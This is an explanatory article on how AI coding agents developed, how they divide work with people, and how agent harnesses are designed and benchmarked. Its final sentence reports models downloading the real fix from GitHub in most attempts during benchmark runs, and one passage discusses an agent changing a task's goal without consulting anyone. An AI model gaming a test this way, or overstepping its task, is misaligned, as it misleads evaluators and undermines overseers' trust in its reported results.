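# AI agents as contributors to software: from assisting a person to semi-autonomous work

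## How AI coding tools moved from suggestions to whole tasks

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task in ordinary language, works on it with much the same tools a programmer uses, and returns a finished change for someone to review. Coding agents became common in 2025. Earlier AI coding tools mostly suggested a line of code or answered a question, and the programmer used or discarded the result. Both kinds use the same sort of language model, but agents handle more of the job. That difference is hard to understand without knowing roughly how a change gets into a software project.

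### Language models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the process to produce whole paragraphs or files of code. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. A good part of that text is source code, which programmers have been publishing for decades on sites such as GitHub.

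Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can learn this way without being shown a correct answer, as long as the person or program can recognise one.

By itself, a language model can only produce text, so it needs tool calls to open a file or run a program. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command, and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request, the harness (the program around the model) carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. The chain of actions is often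 short. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, put the average at about ten actions per user instruction, though some instructions led to more than a hundred.

### How a change enters a software project

Suppose a calendar program rejects the date 29 February. A user who notices this files an issue, a written report of a fault or request for a feature. The project's repository stores all its files and the history of every change to them. To fix the fault, a programmer first makes a branch, a separate line of work in which her edits don't affect the main version. She finds the faulty function, corrects it and records the edit as a commit, a saved set of changes with a short note on their purpose. Then she pushes the commit, which means uploading it to the shared server.

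The push usually sets off automated tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Here, a test might enter 29 February 2028 and check that the calendar accepts it. Hundreds of older tests also run, in case the correction has broken something else. This routine is called continuous integration. GitHub's service for automating such jobs ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, as Kumari reported in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (2026).

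Next, the programmer opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for review. A colleague reads it and may ask for revisions. A maintainer, who has authority over what enters the project's code, makes the final decision. If the maintainer accepts the pull request, the correction is merged, meaning it becomes part of the shared code.

Developers can also turn a finished fix like this one into an executable task, which is a programming task with a runnable copy of the code and tests that check the result. They package the repository as it stood before the fix so that it runs, and keep the test for 29 February. An attempt succeeds if the test that used to fail now passes and the older ones still do. They use such tasks to measure agents and to produce the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

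### From completion to unattended runs

The first step was code completion inside the editor. On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021) launched a technical preview of Copilot, which ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on data with a large share of public source code. As the programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next line or an entire function, and she could accept the suggestion or keep typing. GitHub also promised alternatives "without having to tediously tailor a search for answers on the internet". Copilot reduced routine typing and searching, but it helped only modestly with the calendar fault. The programmer still had to find the function, because suggestions appeared only where she had put her cursor.

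Chat tools came next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and GitHub added a chat window to Copilot. Programmers could now paste in a faulty function, describe the problem, and get back an explanation with a rewritten version. They no longer wrote the first draft or searched through manuals, but they had to copy the new code into the file, run it, and paste the error message back into the chat when it failed.

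By the mid-2020s, models had become very good at writing short, self-contained pieces of code. On HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises, success rates rose from single digits to over 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The survey also lists abilities that such scores don't measure, including awareness of a large existing codebase and fit with the way teams work. Most of the work in the calendar example is of this kind, while the correction itself may be a single line.

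In 2024 developers connected the model directly to the repository. In March the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own command line, editor and web browser. A few weeks later, researchers at Princeton University released SWE-agent, an open-source system that let a language model search, edit and run a project's code. These early agents failed on most realistic tasks, but the model now received error messages directly, so the programmer no longer had to relay them. She described the fault, watched the agent try fixes, and stepped in when it went wrong.

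The next tools could work without a person watching. On 19 May 2025 GitHub (2025) opened a public preview of its Copilot coding agent, to which a person assigns an issue as she would to another developer. GitHub called it its first asynchronous software engineering agent, meaning that nobody has to wait while it runs. Microsoft's training course *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* describes the steps. The agent adds an eyes emoji to the issue, creates a branch, opens a draft pull request linked to the issue, and starts work. In its own cloud environment, it explores the repository, edits files and runs the project's tests before it pushes anything. It then tags the person for review, and she can ask for changes by commenting on the pull request. GitHub said that a project's existing branch protections still applied.

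With the calendar fault, a maintainer could assign the issue to the agent, do something else and come back to a pull request. The agent did all the work between the issue and the review, but the maintainer still chose the issue and decided whether to merge. Products and teams differ a good deal in what they let an agent do between assignment and review without asking.

People who work interactively with coding tools have handed over a similar portion of the work. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, separating planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. These proportions are rough because a language model classified the decisions from transcripts. They also exclude runs with no person in the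 conversation, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

In 2026 the runs grew longer and people began to start several at once. Kumari describes one agent repairing a fault while another builds a feature and a third checks existing code. At its developer conference on 28 October, GitHub showed an app that runs agent work in parallel sessions across several repositories (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*). A cloud session can also move from the app to the editor or the command line without restarting. Some agents now keep track of a job over several days and direct other, more specialised agents. Anthropic reports an extreme case in which its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. A long run does not guarantee a good result, and researchers separately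 measure how long a task agents can finish reliably.

At this stage, the person stopped taking tasks one after another. She keeps a queue and returns to whichever piece of work is ready. Use of the tools has shifted in that direction. According to GitHub figures reported by the Japanese technology site @IT in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), 55% of Copilot's monthly users now use its agent features, up from 35% a year earlier. Use of the cloud agent, which works independently on an assigned task, grew by 230%, while use of agents through chat grew by 85%. These are growth rates, so chat may well still be the more used of the two.

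### Why software came first

The usual explanation is based on the nature of the work, and most of it is sound. The work is entirely digital and, unlike boiler repair, requires no physical action from an agent. Issues, code, error messages and reviewers' comments are all text, which language models can read and produce. Programmers had also left an enormous public record of their work, which AI developers could use to train models.

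Code can also be run, so a faulty program often fails within seconds, and the error message helps with the next attempt, whereas a mistake in a lawyer's memo may go unnoticed for months. During training, tests can score millions of attempts without a human reader. Tests are also useful once the tools are in use. When Anthropic wanted to judge whether a session had succeeded, it could look for passing tests and for commits that matched the request. Few other office jobs leave such evidence. Still, a test checks only what its author thought of. For example, a calendar program that wrongly accepted 29 February in every year would pass a test that checked only 2028.

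GitHub's data on programming languages only partly support the point about checking. AI involvement shows up in roughly 40–44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, and in about 21–34% of those in Java, C# and C++. @IT reports that people who use agents tend to choose languages that make the output easy to verify. That fits TypeScript and Rust, whose compilers reject many mistakes before the program runs. It fits the other languages less well, since Java and C# also have strict compilers and Python normally runs without any such check. The age of the projects probably explains part of the gap. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) compared projects begun after August 2025 with older ones, and found Rust, TypeScript and Python over-represented among the new projects that use agents, and Java, C# and C++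 under-represented.

Mistakes in code are also usually easy to undo before release. An agent's bad edit sits on a branch, where it harms nobody, and a maintainer can reverse it using the repository's history even after a merge. This lowers the risk of letting an unreliable agent try. The protection is weaker once the code is deployed, because reversing a commit does not restore customer records that a faulty release has deleted.

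Another reason is that the people who build these systems are programmers, and they built for themselves first. When Robbes and colleagues looked at the subjects of new projects with agent activity, AI was by far the most common, especially agents and coding tools. They call this "dogfooding", the industry's word for makers using their own product. Software firms had both the demand and the expert testers in-house, which would have given coding a head start even if its results had been harder to check.

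### How common agents are now

Agents leave traces in a repository that outside researchers can count, such as configuration files with instructions for them or commits that name them as co-author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) used this method to estimate that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed signs of agents in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found 22–29% in a set of 128,018 projects in February 2026. In early April, Robbes and colleagues found 26–33% for the older projects and 72–76% for nearly 13,000 new ones. A single trace is enough to count a project as an adopter, so these figures don't measure how much of the work agents do. The figure for new projects may also be too high, because the researchers included only projects with at least 100 commits, and a project a few months old reaches that number sooner with an agent's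 help.

The most recent measure comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report, published on 28 October 2026. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests in September, about six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). GitHub sells one of these agents, and it counted activity without assessing the quality of the software. People may have heavily rewritten the agents' drafts, and the figures don't measure what share of these pull requests maintainers accept.

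The same figures imply a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September. Pull requests not attributed to agents also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Either people working without agents opened many more pull requests in those six months, or GitHub fails to detect many agents.

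## What separates assistance, contribution and collaboration

GitHub's count of pull requests that began with an agent's draft covers very different ways of working. One draft may come from an agent that ran alone overnight, another from a programmer who argued with the AI over every function. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) notes that people often call the language models they use at work collaborators or teammates, but those words don't distinguish between these arrangements. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who starts the work, who decides how to do it, who can change the goal, and who accepts the result.

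In assistance, the AI supplies material for work that a person directs and completes. In contribution, the AI completes a bounded task and submits the result, such as a pull request, for others to accept or reject. In collaboration, the person and the AI both shape the goal and the plan, and each revises its work in response to the other. The terms describe how a person and an AI divide a piece of work, so the same product can assist on one task and contribute on another.

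| | Assistance | Contribution | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The person | Usually a person, by assigning a task | Either |
| Who decides how to do it? | The person | The agent, within the task | Both |
| Who can change the goal? | The person | The person | Either can propose a change, and the other responds |
| Who accepts the result? | The person, piece by piece | A maintainer, as a finished whole | Usually the person, after both have revised it |

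### One bug, three arrangements

A date parser is a function that turns text such as "04/05/2026" into a date that a program can calculate with. Suppose a British customer complains that an invoice due on 4 May appears as due on 5 April. The parser reads the first number as the month, as Americans do.

With assistance, the programmer makes every important decision, even if the AI types most of the characters. She reads the complaint, finds the parser and decides that it should follow the country in the customer's settings. She asks the AI how the date library handles regional formats. Then she starts typing a condition, accepts the suggested ending, and rejects another suggestion because it covers only Britain. She runs the tests and opens the pull request herself.

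In contribution, a maintainer assigns the issue to an agent. The agent reproduces the fault, finds two places in the code that call the parser, and chooses to pass the country setting to both. It adds tests for British and American dates, runs them and opens a pull request. The maintainer comments that Canadians use both orders, the agent pushes a revision, and the maintainer merges it. The agent decided nearly everything about how to fix the fault, but it never questioned whether the issue described the right problem.

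With collaboration, the programmer and the AI look at the issue together before either writes any code, and they settle on a goal that neither had at the start. The AI reads the code around the parser and points out that customers also upload files from suppliers abroad, so the country setting will often be wrong. It proposes that the parser stop and ask whenever a date is ambiguous. The programmer had forgotten about the uploads, but she knows most of them run at night, when nobody is there to answer. She suggests that each file declare its date order once, at the top. The AI drops its plan, works out the format of the declaration, and finds old files that mix both orders. They agree to reject those with a clear error message. She writes the notice to customers while the AI changes the parser.

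The contributing agent had more independence than the collaborating AI but less influence over what the team built, so "collaboration" is a poor name for the highest level of autonomy. Borderline cases mostly depend on whether the AI helps set the goal. In the comment about Canada, the maintainer asked for better work on the same task. If the agent had written in its pull request that uploads were the real problem, and the maintainer had rewritten the issue in response, the two would have begun to collaborate.

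### Five levels of user involvement

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by how far their designers intend them to work without the user. It defines five levels, each named after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that a company builds for itself, has adopted these levels. Scales of this kind go back to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published ten levels of automation for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

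At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second she is a collaborator, who plans with the agent, works in parallel with it, and can edit its work or take over at any time. At the third she is a consultant. The agent plans and leads the work, asks for her knowledge and preferences, and may let her change its work only by sending it comments. At the fourth she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential step. At the fifth she is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency stop. With the date parser, a consultant-level agent would ask which date orders the customers use, while an approver-level agent would pick one and ask only before it touched stored invoices.

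Assistance corresponds closely to the operator level, and collaboration fairly well to the collaborator level. Contribution spans the upper levels, and Feng and colleagues place both Devin and SWE-agent at the approver level. But the levels describe a person's involvement while the agent runs, not who accepts the result afterwards. An observer-level agent could fix the date parser without consulting anyone and open a pull request that the maintainer then closes. Within the project, such an agent is only semi-autonomous because, although it doesn't need approval for each step, people set its limits and keep some decisions, such as whether to merge.

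Feng and colleagues also claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They imagine giving the same research request to one agent at all five levels of autonomy, without changing its model, tools or computer. At the lowest level, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At the highest, it delivers the whole report unprompted. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues tied autonomy more closely to capability, with autonomy increasing as capability grows.

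The claim is plainly right in one direction, since a developer can make a very strong coding agent ask before every edit without changing its ability. It takes more argument to settle whether a developer can sensibly let a weak agent work on its own.

### Can a weak agent usefully work alone?

Feng and colleagues think an agent with very limited abilities can still work without supervision, provided that the task is simple and well defined. They describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs large numbers of calculations in the background with nobody watching.

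Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) take a more guarded view in *Separating Capability from Permission*, based on practice. All six work at ExxonMobil, which needs rules for many kinds of AI system. They grade what a system can do and what it may do on two five-step scales, and the capability grade sets a ceiling on the permission grade. Below that ceiling, the company decides based on the possible damage, whether anyone can reverse it, and who answers for it. A less capable system can therefore have more freedom than a stronger one that its owner restricts, but a system that only returns an answer when called can never get permission to run a workflow. They count a coding agent's commits as reversible and an agent's commands to a chemical plant as irreversible.

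The word "usefully" makes capability relevant again, because somebody has to deal with the agent's failures. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to fix a typical small bug and ten minutes to check an agent's attempt. If she sends every bug to the agent first and fixes the failures herself, she spends ten minutes on each bug plus an hour on each failure, so she saves time if the agent succeeds more than one time in six. In general, the success rate has to exceed the checking time divided by the fixing time. If checking takes fifty minutes, the agent must succeed more than five times in six. If automated tests reject every bad attempt before she sees it, almost any success rate saves her time, though the runs still cost money.

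This calculation assumes she catches every bad fix. A wrong date she misses may stay in customers' invoices for months, and one such mistake can cancel the savings from many good fixes.

A weak agent can be useful with high autonomy when the task is narrow, the results are easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo. This supports Feng and colleagues partly because of what "weak" means here, since an agent that does badly on broad tests may be good at the narrow task. Developers can grant autonomy at any level of capability, but how much is worth granting depends on how often the agent succeeds at the particular job.

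Their own proposal for measuring autonomy has the same dependence. An evaluator first runs the agent without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as observer-level. If it falls short, a person adds approvals, then advice, then closer involvement, until the agent reaches that rate. This finds the least help the agent needs to succeed. An agent given a better model would probably earn a higher level on the same tasks, even if its designer changed nothing else.

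### Who opens the pull request and who merges it

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, used GitHub records to study how humans and agents divide work. They collected 33,600 pull requests involving five tools (Cursor, Devin, Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's tool), dropped those without a commit or a final outcome, and reconstructed the histories of the remaining 29,585. They labeled whoever made the first commit the initiator and whoever merged the pull request the approver. The initiator could be a human or an agent, and the approver could be a human, an agent or, if the pull request never merged, nobody, which gives six possible combinations.

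The tools fell into two distinct groups according to who initiated the pull requests. Agents initiated at least 96% of them for Cursor, Devin and Copilot, which Chung and Hassan call collaborator tools. Humans initiated at least 95.6% for OpenAI and Claude Code, the assistant tools. OpenAI supplied about 70% of the whole sample and Claude Code only 338 pull requests, so the result for assistant tools mainly reflects OpenAI. Merging remained a human task in both groups. An agent both initiated and merged a pull request in only 14 cases, under 0.1%.

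If anything, the figure for merges overstates how much agents decided. Including pull requests that humans initiated, Chung and Hassan found 54 merges by an automated account. In 33 of them, a person had completed a review first, and the software only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person could have set a rule to merge anything that passes the tests, and GitHub's timelines don't show such rules. The account was typically a general automation bot, far less capable than a language model. Some projects evidently still let it merge, which is consistent with the argument for giving weak systems freedom on narrow tasks.

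A person merging a pull request is poor evidence that anyone examined it closely. In the data, 76.5% of OpenAI's pull requests reached an outcome with no recorded review, while 90.3% of Copilot's were reviewed. Project rules probably explain part of this difference, because it partly reversed when Chung and Hassan compared tools within the same 34 projects. Their data also don't show whether a review was a thirty-second approval or a careful reading.

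The figure for initiation needs more caution. When a maintainer assigns the date bug to Copilot, she has started the work, but the pull request counts as agent-initiated because Copilot makes the first commit. Chung and Hassan also identified agents by GitHub's label for automated accounts or by names containing words such as "copilot" or "devin", so a tool that committed through its user's account would count as human however independently it worked. Within the 34 shared projects, agents initiated 97.1% of pull requests for one group of tools and 0.3% for the other. Chung and Hassan attribute the gap to tool design, but it could also come largely from which accounts the products commit through. In addition, more than nine in ten of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, when Copilot's agent was only months old.

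The label "collaborator" can mislead readers who compare Chung and Hassan with Feng and colleagues. Chung and Hassan apply it to a tool that carries a task through to a pull request and leaves people to decide whether to accept it, which is close to a contributor as defined above. Feng and colleagues apply it to the user, at the second-lowest of their five levels. Chung and Hassan therefore class Devin as a collaborator tool, while Feng's scheme places it two levels above "collaborator". Morris and colleagues use the label for an AI that coordinates goals and tasks with a person as an equal. They also use "consultant" for the AI, whereas Feng's scheme uses it for the user.

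### Who shapes the goal

Commit histories rarely show where a goal came from, so that evidence has to come from conversations. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for extracting it. CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, each small enough to check separately. For the date parser, the outcome might be correct imports, and one requirement might be that every file declares its date order. A language model splits the conversation into small actions, such as a request, a constraint or a piece of code. It then judges which actions led to each requirement, either directly or by prompting the other party to think of it. CoTrace adds up these influences to calculate each party's share. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the judgements.

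Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations from five chat platforms, of which 177 were about programming and the rest about data analysis, writing or planning. The models did 11–26% of the goal shaping and 96–99% of the execution, depending on the type of task. They seldom set the overall outcome but contributed more to the detailed requirements, especially in technical work, where they added technical constraints and correctness checks that users rarely specified. Anthropic separately found that users make most planning decisions and few execution decisions, which is consistent with these results.

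Much of the models' influence was indirect. In a sample of 30 user-written requirements, the most common trigger, at 60%, was AI output that the user wanted to add to or change. A pull request can also prompt new requirements during review, which is one way a contribution can become a collaboration.

Agents shaped goals less than chat systems did. In data analysis, the AI created 47% of the requirements in chat and under 6% in sessions with an agent. The chat and agent sessions involved different people and models, so Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled simulation. They used the same models in two settings and changed only whether the AI had to send a message before using a tool. The AI contributed 42.9% of the requirements when it had to send a message first and 24.5% when it didn't. Agents that could skip the message mostly wrote after acting, usually to report what they had done.

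The simulation supports Feng and colleagues' claim about design better than their imaginary research agent does, because a small change in the rules altered the AI's role even though the models stayed the same. The simulation is still limited, because language models also played the users and none of the simulated tasks was programming.

In the same simulations, more AI influence didn't produce better work. The number of requirements that came out of a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002). People are also bad at judging who did what. Ten participants planned a trip with an AI, rated each side's contribution on a five-point scale, and rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. On average, they rated their own share of the execution 1.8 points lower the second time. The group was small, and CoTrace's scores may have swayed the participants, as Kim and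 colleagues acknowledge.

### What developers ask of an agent

Developers' written instructions show which arrangement they have in mind. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 91 rule files at Google, each containing a project's standing instructions to its coding agent. Two of the researchers analysed 15 files by hand to list the behaviours developers wanted, and a language model then labelled the rest. In a check of five files, 94.4% of the model's labels were correct, and it applied 91.2% of the labels it should have.

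The list has 15 behaviours under four headings: following standards and processes, ensuring code quality, solving problems effectively, and collaborating with the developer. The two most common are covered by rules about the project's own workflows and conventions, such as where to register a new test (about 92% of files), and instructions to learn about the project before acting (90%). The collaborative behaviours are much rarer. About 31% of files have rules on how to communicate, 25% on when to ask for help, 14% on learning from feedback, and 9% (eight files) on planning together and weighing alternatives. One of those eight includes an instruction to challenge ambiguous requests and propose something better.

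Most of these developers were writing instructions for a contributor who would fit into an existing project. Dong and colleagues saw even the rules about planning and asking for help as mainly a way to prevent damage. These rules keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act or approve before the work goes on. That gives the developer control but doesn't necessarily give the agent any say in the goal.

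The percentages are an unreliable measure of how much developers value each behaviour. The files date from July 2025, about a month after Google introduced them, and come from early adopters at one company. People also write down what an agent can't guess, such as the command that runs the tests. A developer who enjoys arguing with an agent about the plan can do so without writing a rule for it.

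### Does collaboration need a shared intention?

Some philosophers would not call any of this collaboration. Köhler (2020) argues in *Instrumental Robots* that an AI working under supervision isn't acting together with its supervisor, just as two people who happen to walk next to each other aren't walking together. He was replying to Sven Nyholm, who had compared the pair to an adult and a child robbing a bank, where the child does most of the work and the adult supervises and bears the responsibility. Köhler agrees that the human is responsible, but he argues that this is because she uses the AI as an instrument.

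In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Evans, Robbins and Bryson argue against calling machines collaborators because collaboration assumes parties with comparable powers of intention and responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its goals, they argue, but a human always chooses those goals. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025) argues that human collaborators form a "we-intention", a joint commitment to doing something together, which an AI without consciousness cannot share.

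Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, judge whether an AI is collaborating by what it does. They argue that if an AI given a broad request for a climate report moved the focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adaptation, "collaboration" would describe its function, because it would have helped to determine the objective. But a collaborator would have raised the change first, and an agent that makes it without consulting anyone has exceeded its task. Mukherjee and Chang write elsewhere in the article that research agents fall short of being collaborators because people keep control of the purpose.

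A better functional reply is to define collaboration by behaviour. Two parties collaborate when each can propose a change to the goal and each revises its plan when the other objects. The conversation about uploaded files meets that definition, whatever is happening inside the AI. This doesn't refute the argument from consciousness, but that argument has no bearing on how a team should divide the work of fixing a bug.

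Köhler's argument is harder to dismiss because he already accepts a functional account of the mind, in which a state is an intention if it plays an intention's role in producing behaviour. He still doubts that current AI has what acting together requires. His examples were systems such as self-driving cars and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which can't discuss a goal with anyone. Today's language models can, but to satisfy him they would also have to keep track of the shared goal, notice when the other party has understood it differently, and repair the misunderstanding. Current systems often support this poorly, according to *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*.

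The point about status still holds under the functional reply. The programmer can overrule the AI or end the session, but the AI has no such power over her, and people remain accountable for the merged code. Evans, Robbins and Bryson add that an AI "co-worker" will usually belong to the employer, whose interests may differ from those of the person working with it.

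## How a coding agent works through a task

The maintainer assigned the date-parser issue to an agent, which ran a loop of tool calls and returned a finished pull request. The loop is simple, but much of the engineering in a harness goes into handling runs of dozens or hundreds of steps.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In outline, such a loop runs as follows:

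1. The harness builds the model's input from its standing instructions, the list of tools, the task and the history so far.
2. The model produces either a request for a tool or a final message.
3. If it produces a final message, the run ends.
4. Otherwise the harness carries out the request and adds both the request and the result to the history.
5. The harness returns to step 1, unless the run has reached a limit on steps or time.

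At step t, the model chooses action aₜ after reading the history hₜ = (I, a₀, o₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where I is the issue and oᵢ is the observation that results from action aᵢ.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so it has to process the history again each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the input is about 100,000 tokens by step 100, and the model has processed about five million in total. Codex reduces the repeated computation by adding new text at the end of the input, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse their earlier work on the unchanged part.

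A run normally ends when the model stops calling tools, which is no evidence that the work is correct. Harnesses therefore add other stopping rules. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows 300 steps, sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical failures. Failing agents tend to keep going. In tests for the benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run by the same model in the same harness.

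Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that seven are built around a simple step-by-step loop. Agentless instead follows a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing fixes and ranking them. Moatless Tools explores a tree of possible next steps and can return to an earlier point when a branch turns out badly.

### The date-parser bug, step by step

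Here is how a run on the date-parser issue might go.

| | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Search the repository for the parser's name | The parser is in `dates.py`; `invoices.py` and `uploads.py` call it |
| Read | Open `dates.py` | The code takes the first number as the month |
| Reproduce | Run the parser on "04/05/2026" for a British customer | It returns 5 April 2026 |
| Edit | Make the parser require a country, and pass one from `invoices.py` | Both files saved |
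| Test | Run all the tests | 212 pass; one fails because `uploads.py` passes no country |
| Repair | Pass the country from `uploads.py`; add a British and an American test | Files saved |
| Test again | Run all the tests | 215 pass |
| Submit | Push the branch and open a pull request | A link to the pull request |

The model then writes a short message describing its changes, and the run ends. The search results had listed both callers, but the model had changed only one, and the failed test revealed the mistake.

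In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving a task for all three models, even after allowing for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. Doubling the odds turns a 50% chance into 67%. Part of this association probably arises because runs that were already going well were more likely to have something to test. Rombaut cites an experiment in which instructions to write more or fewer tests changed the success rate by at most 2.6 points.

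### The parts of a harness

SWE-agent, a Princeton system from 2024, had special commands for moving around a repository. Its developers showed, as Rombaut recounts, that the design of these commands affected the agent's performance. Harnesses still vary in the number of tools they give the model, from none to 37 in Rombaut's sample. All those that let the model act on its own also let it read, search, edit and run code. The small harness mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, through which the model can do all four.

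Fan and colleagues kept the loop the same and changed one part of the harness at a time. They tested four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues that people have checked. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full harness | No planning notes | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
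| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

Without the specialised tools, the smallest model kept calling tools that no longer existed. The largest Nemotron did slightly better with the command line alone than with the full harness, at less than half the cost, apparently because it could pack several operations into one command. Mistral matched it with the full harness but scored 23 points lower with the command line alone, where a third of its runs ended before it had edited a file. The habits a model picks up in training seem to matter here as well as its ability. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points when they moved to another.

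Planning notes are a to-do list that the model writes and updates through a tool. The harness shows the model the current list at every step. For the smallest model, the notes nearly doubled the success rate and cut the share of runs that ended with no edit from 69% to 28%. For the largest Nemotron and Mistral models, success hardly changed but the cost fell by about 30%, mostly because they repeated fewer checks after making the fix.

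A single test log can fill thousands of lines, so harnesses limit tool output. Fan and colleagues cut each tool result to 24,000 characters. Each model response also has a length cap, and how the harness handles a response that hits the cap can determine whether the run succeeds. Liu and Han found that when one model hit the cap in the harness OpenCode, the harness did not prompt it to continue, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. In Claude Code, the same model hit the cap in 52 runs, and the harness prompted it to continue each time.

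Even so, a long history eventually outgrows the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta and Harvard in which a separate call to the model summarises the goals, decisions, errors and remaining work, and leaves the latest messages unchanged. Fan and colleagues found that compression raised the average success rate by 36 points when the window held 32,000 tokens, but by less than 3 points at 128,000. Nearly all the benefit came from runs that would otherwise have hit the limit and stopped. The cheapest method first replaced old tool results with short placeholders and wrote a summary only if that didn't free enough space. The models could also call a tool to restore the removed text, but they almost never did.

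An agent can also save space by using a sub-agent, which is a second run of the loop with its own history. To find all the code that handles dates, the main agent might send a sub-agent through forty files and get back a list of five. The main agent's history then grows by a few lines instead of the contents of forty files. But if the sub-agent missed a file, the main agent has no sign of it.

Finally, something other than the working model can check the work, such as an ordinary program or a second model. After each edit to a Python file, Fan and colleagues' harness reports any syntax errors and undefined names to the model. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score several possible next actions, so that the agent can drop the weak ones before pursuing them. This takes less time than the more common method of running many complete attempts and picking the best.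 The second model can also be wrong, especially if it learned from similar data and has the same blind spots.

### The same model in different harnesses

Wong and colleagues report a large effect from changing the whole harness. They used 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose issues are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified and often require changes to several files. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 43.6% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 52.7% in the Confucius harness, averaged over three runs. For the older Claude 4 Sonnet, the gain was only 2.8 points.

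Most of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement seems to have come from better tools. On 100 of the tasks, they raised its score from 44% to 51%, while context management added only 0.6 points. An automated process had repeatedly refined the wording of the tools' messages. For example, when an edit fails because the model misquoted the line it was replacing, the tool shows the closest match and how to correct the quotation.

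Wong and colleagues also claim that a strong harness can lift a weaker model above a stronger one. The weaker model scored 0.7 points higher than Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored 52.0% in Anthropic's own harness. This is weak evidence because the difference amounts to about five tasks, and they took the Opus score from Anthropic's report instead of running the model in that harness themselves.

Liu and Han found much smaller differences. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier studies had not done. Repeats matter because the same model in the same harness can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks,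 Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, even though Claude Code sends about twenty times as much fixed text with every step.

The agents in these tests had no internet access. In earlier runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

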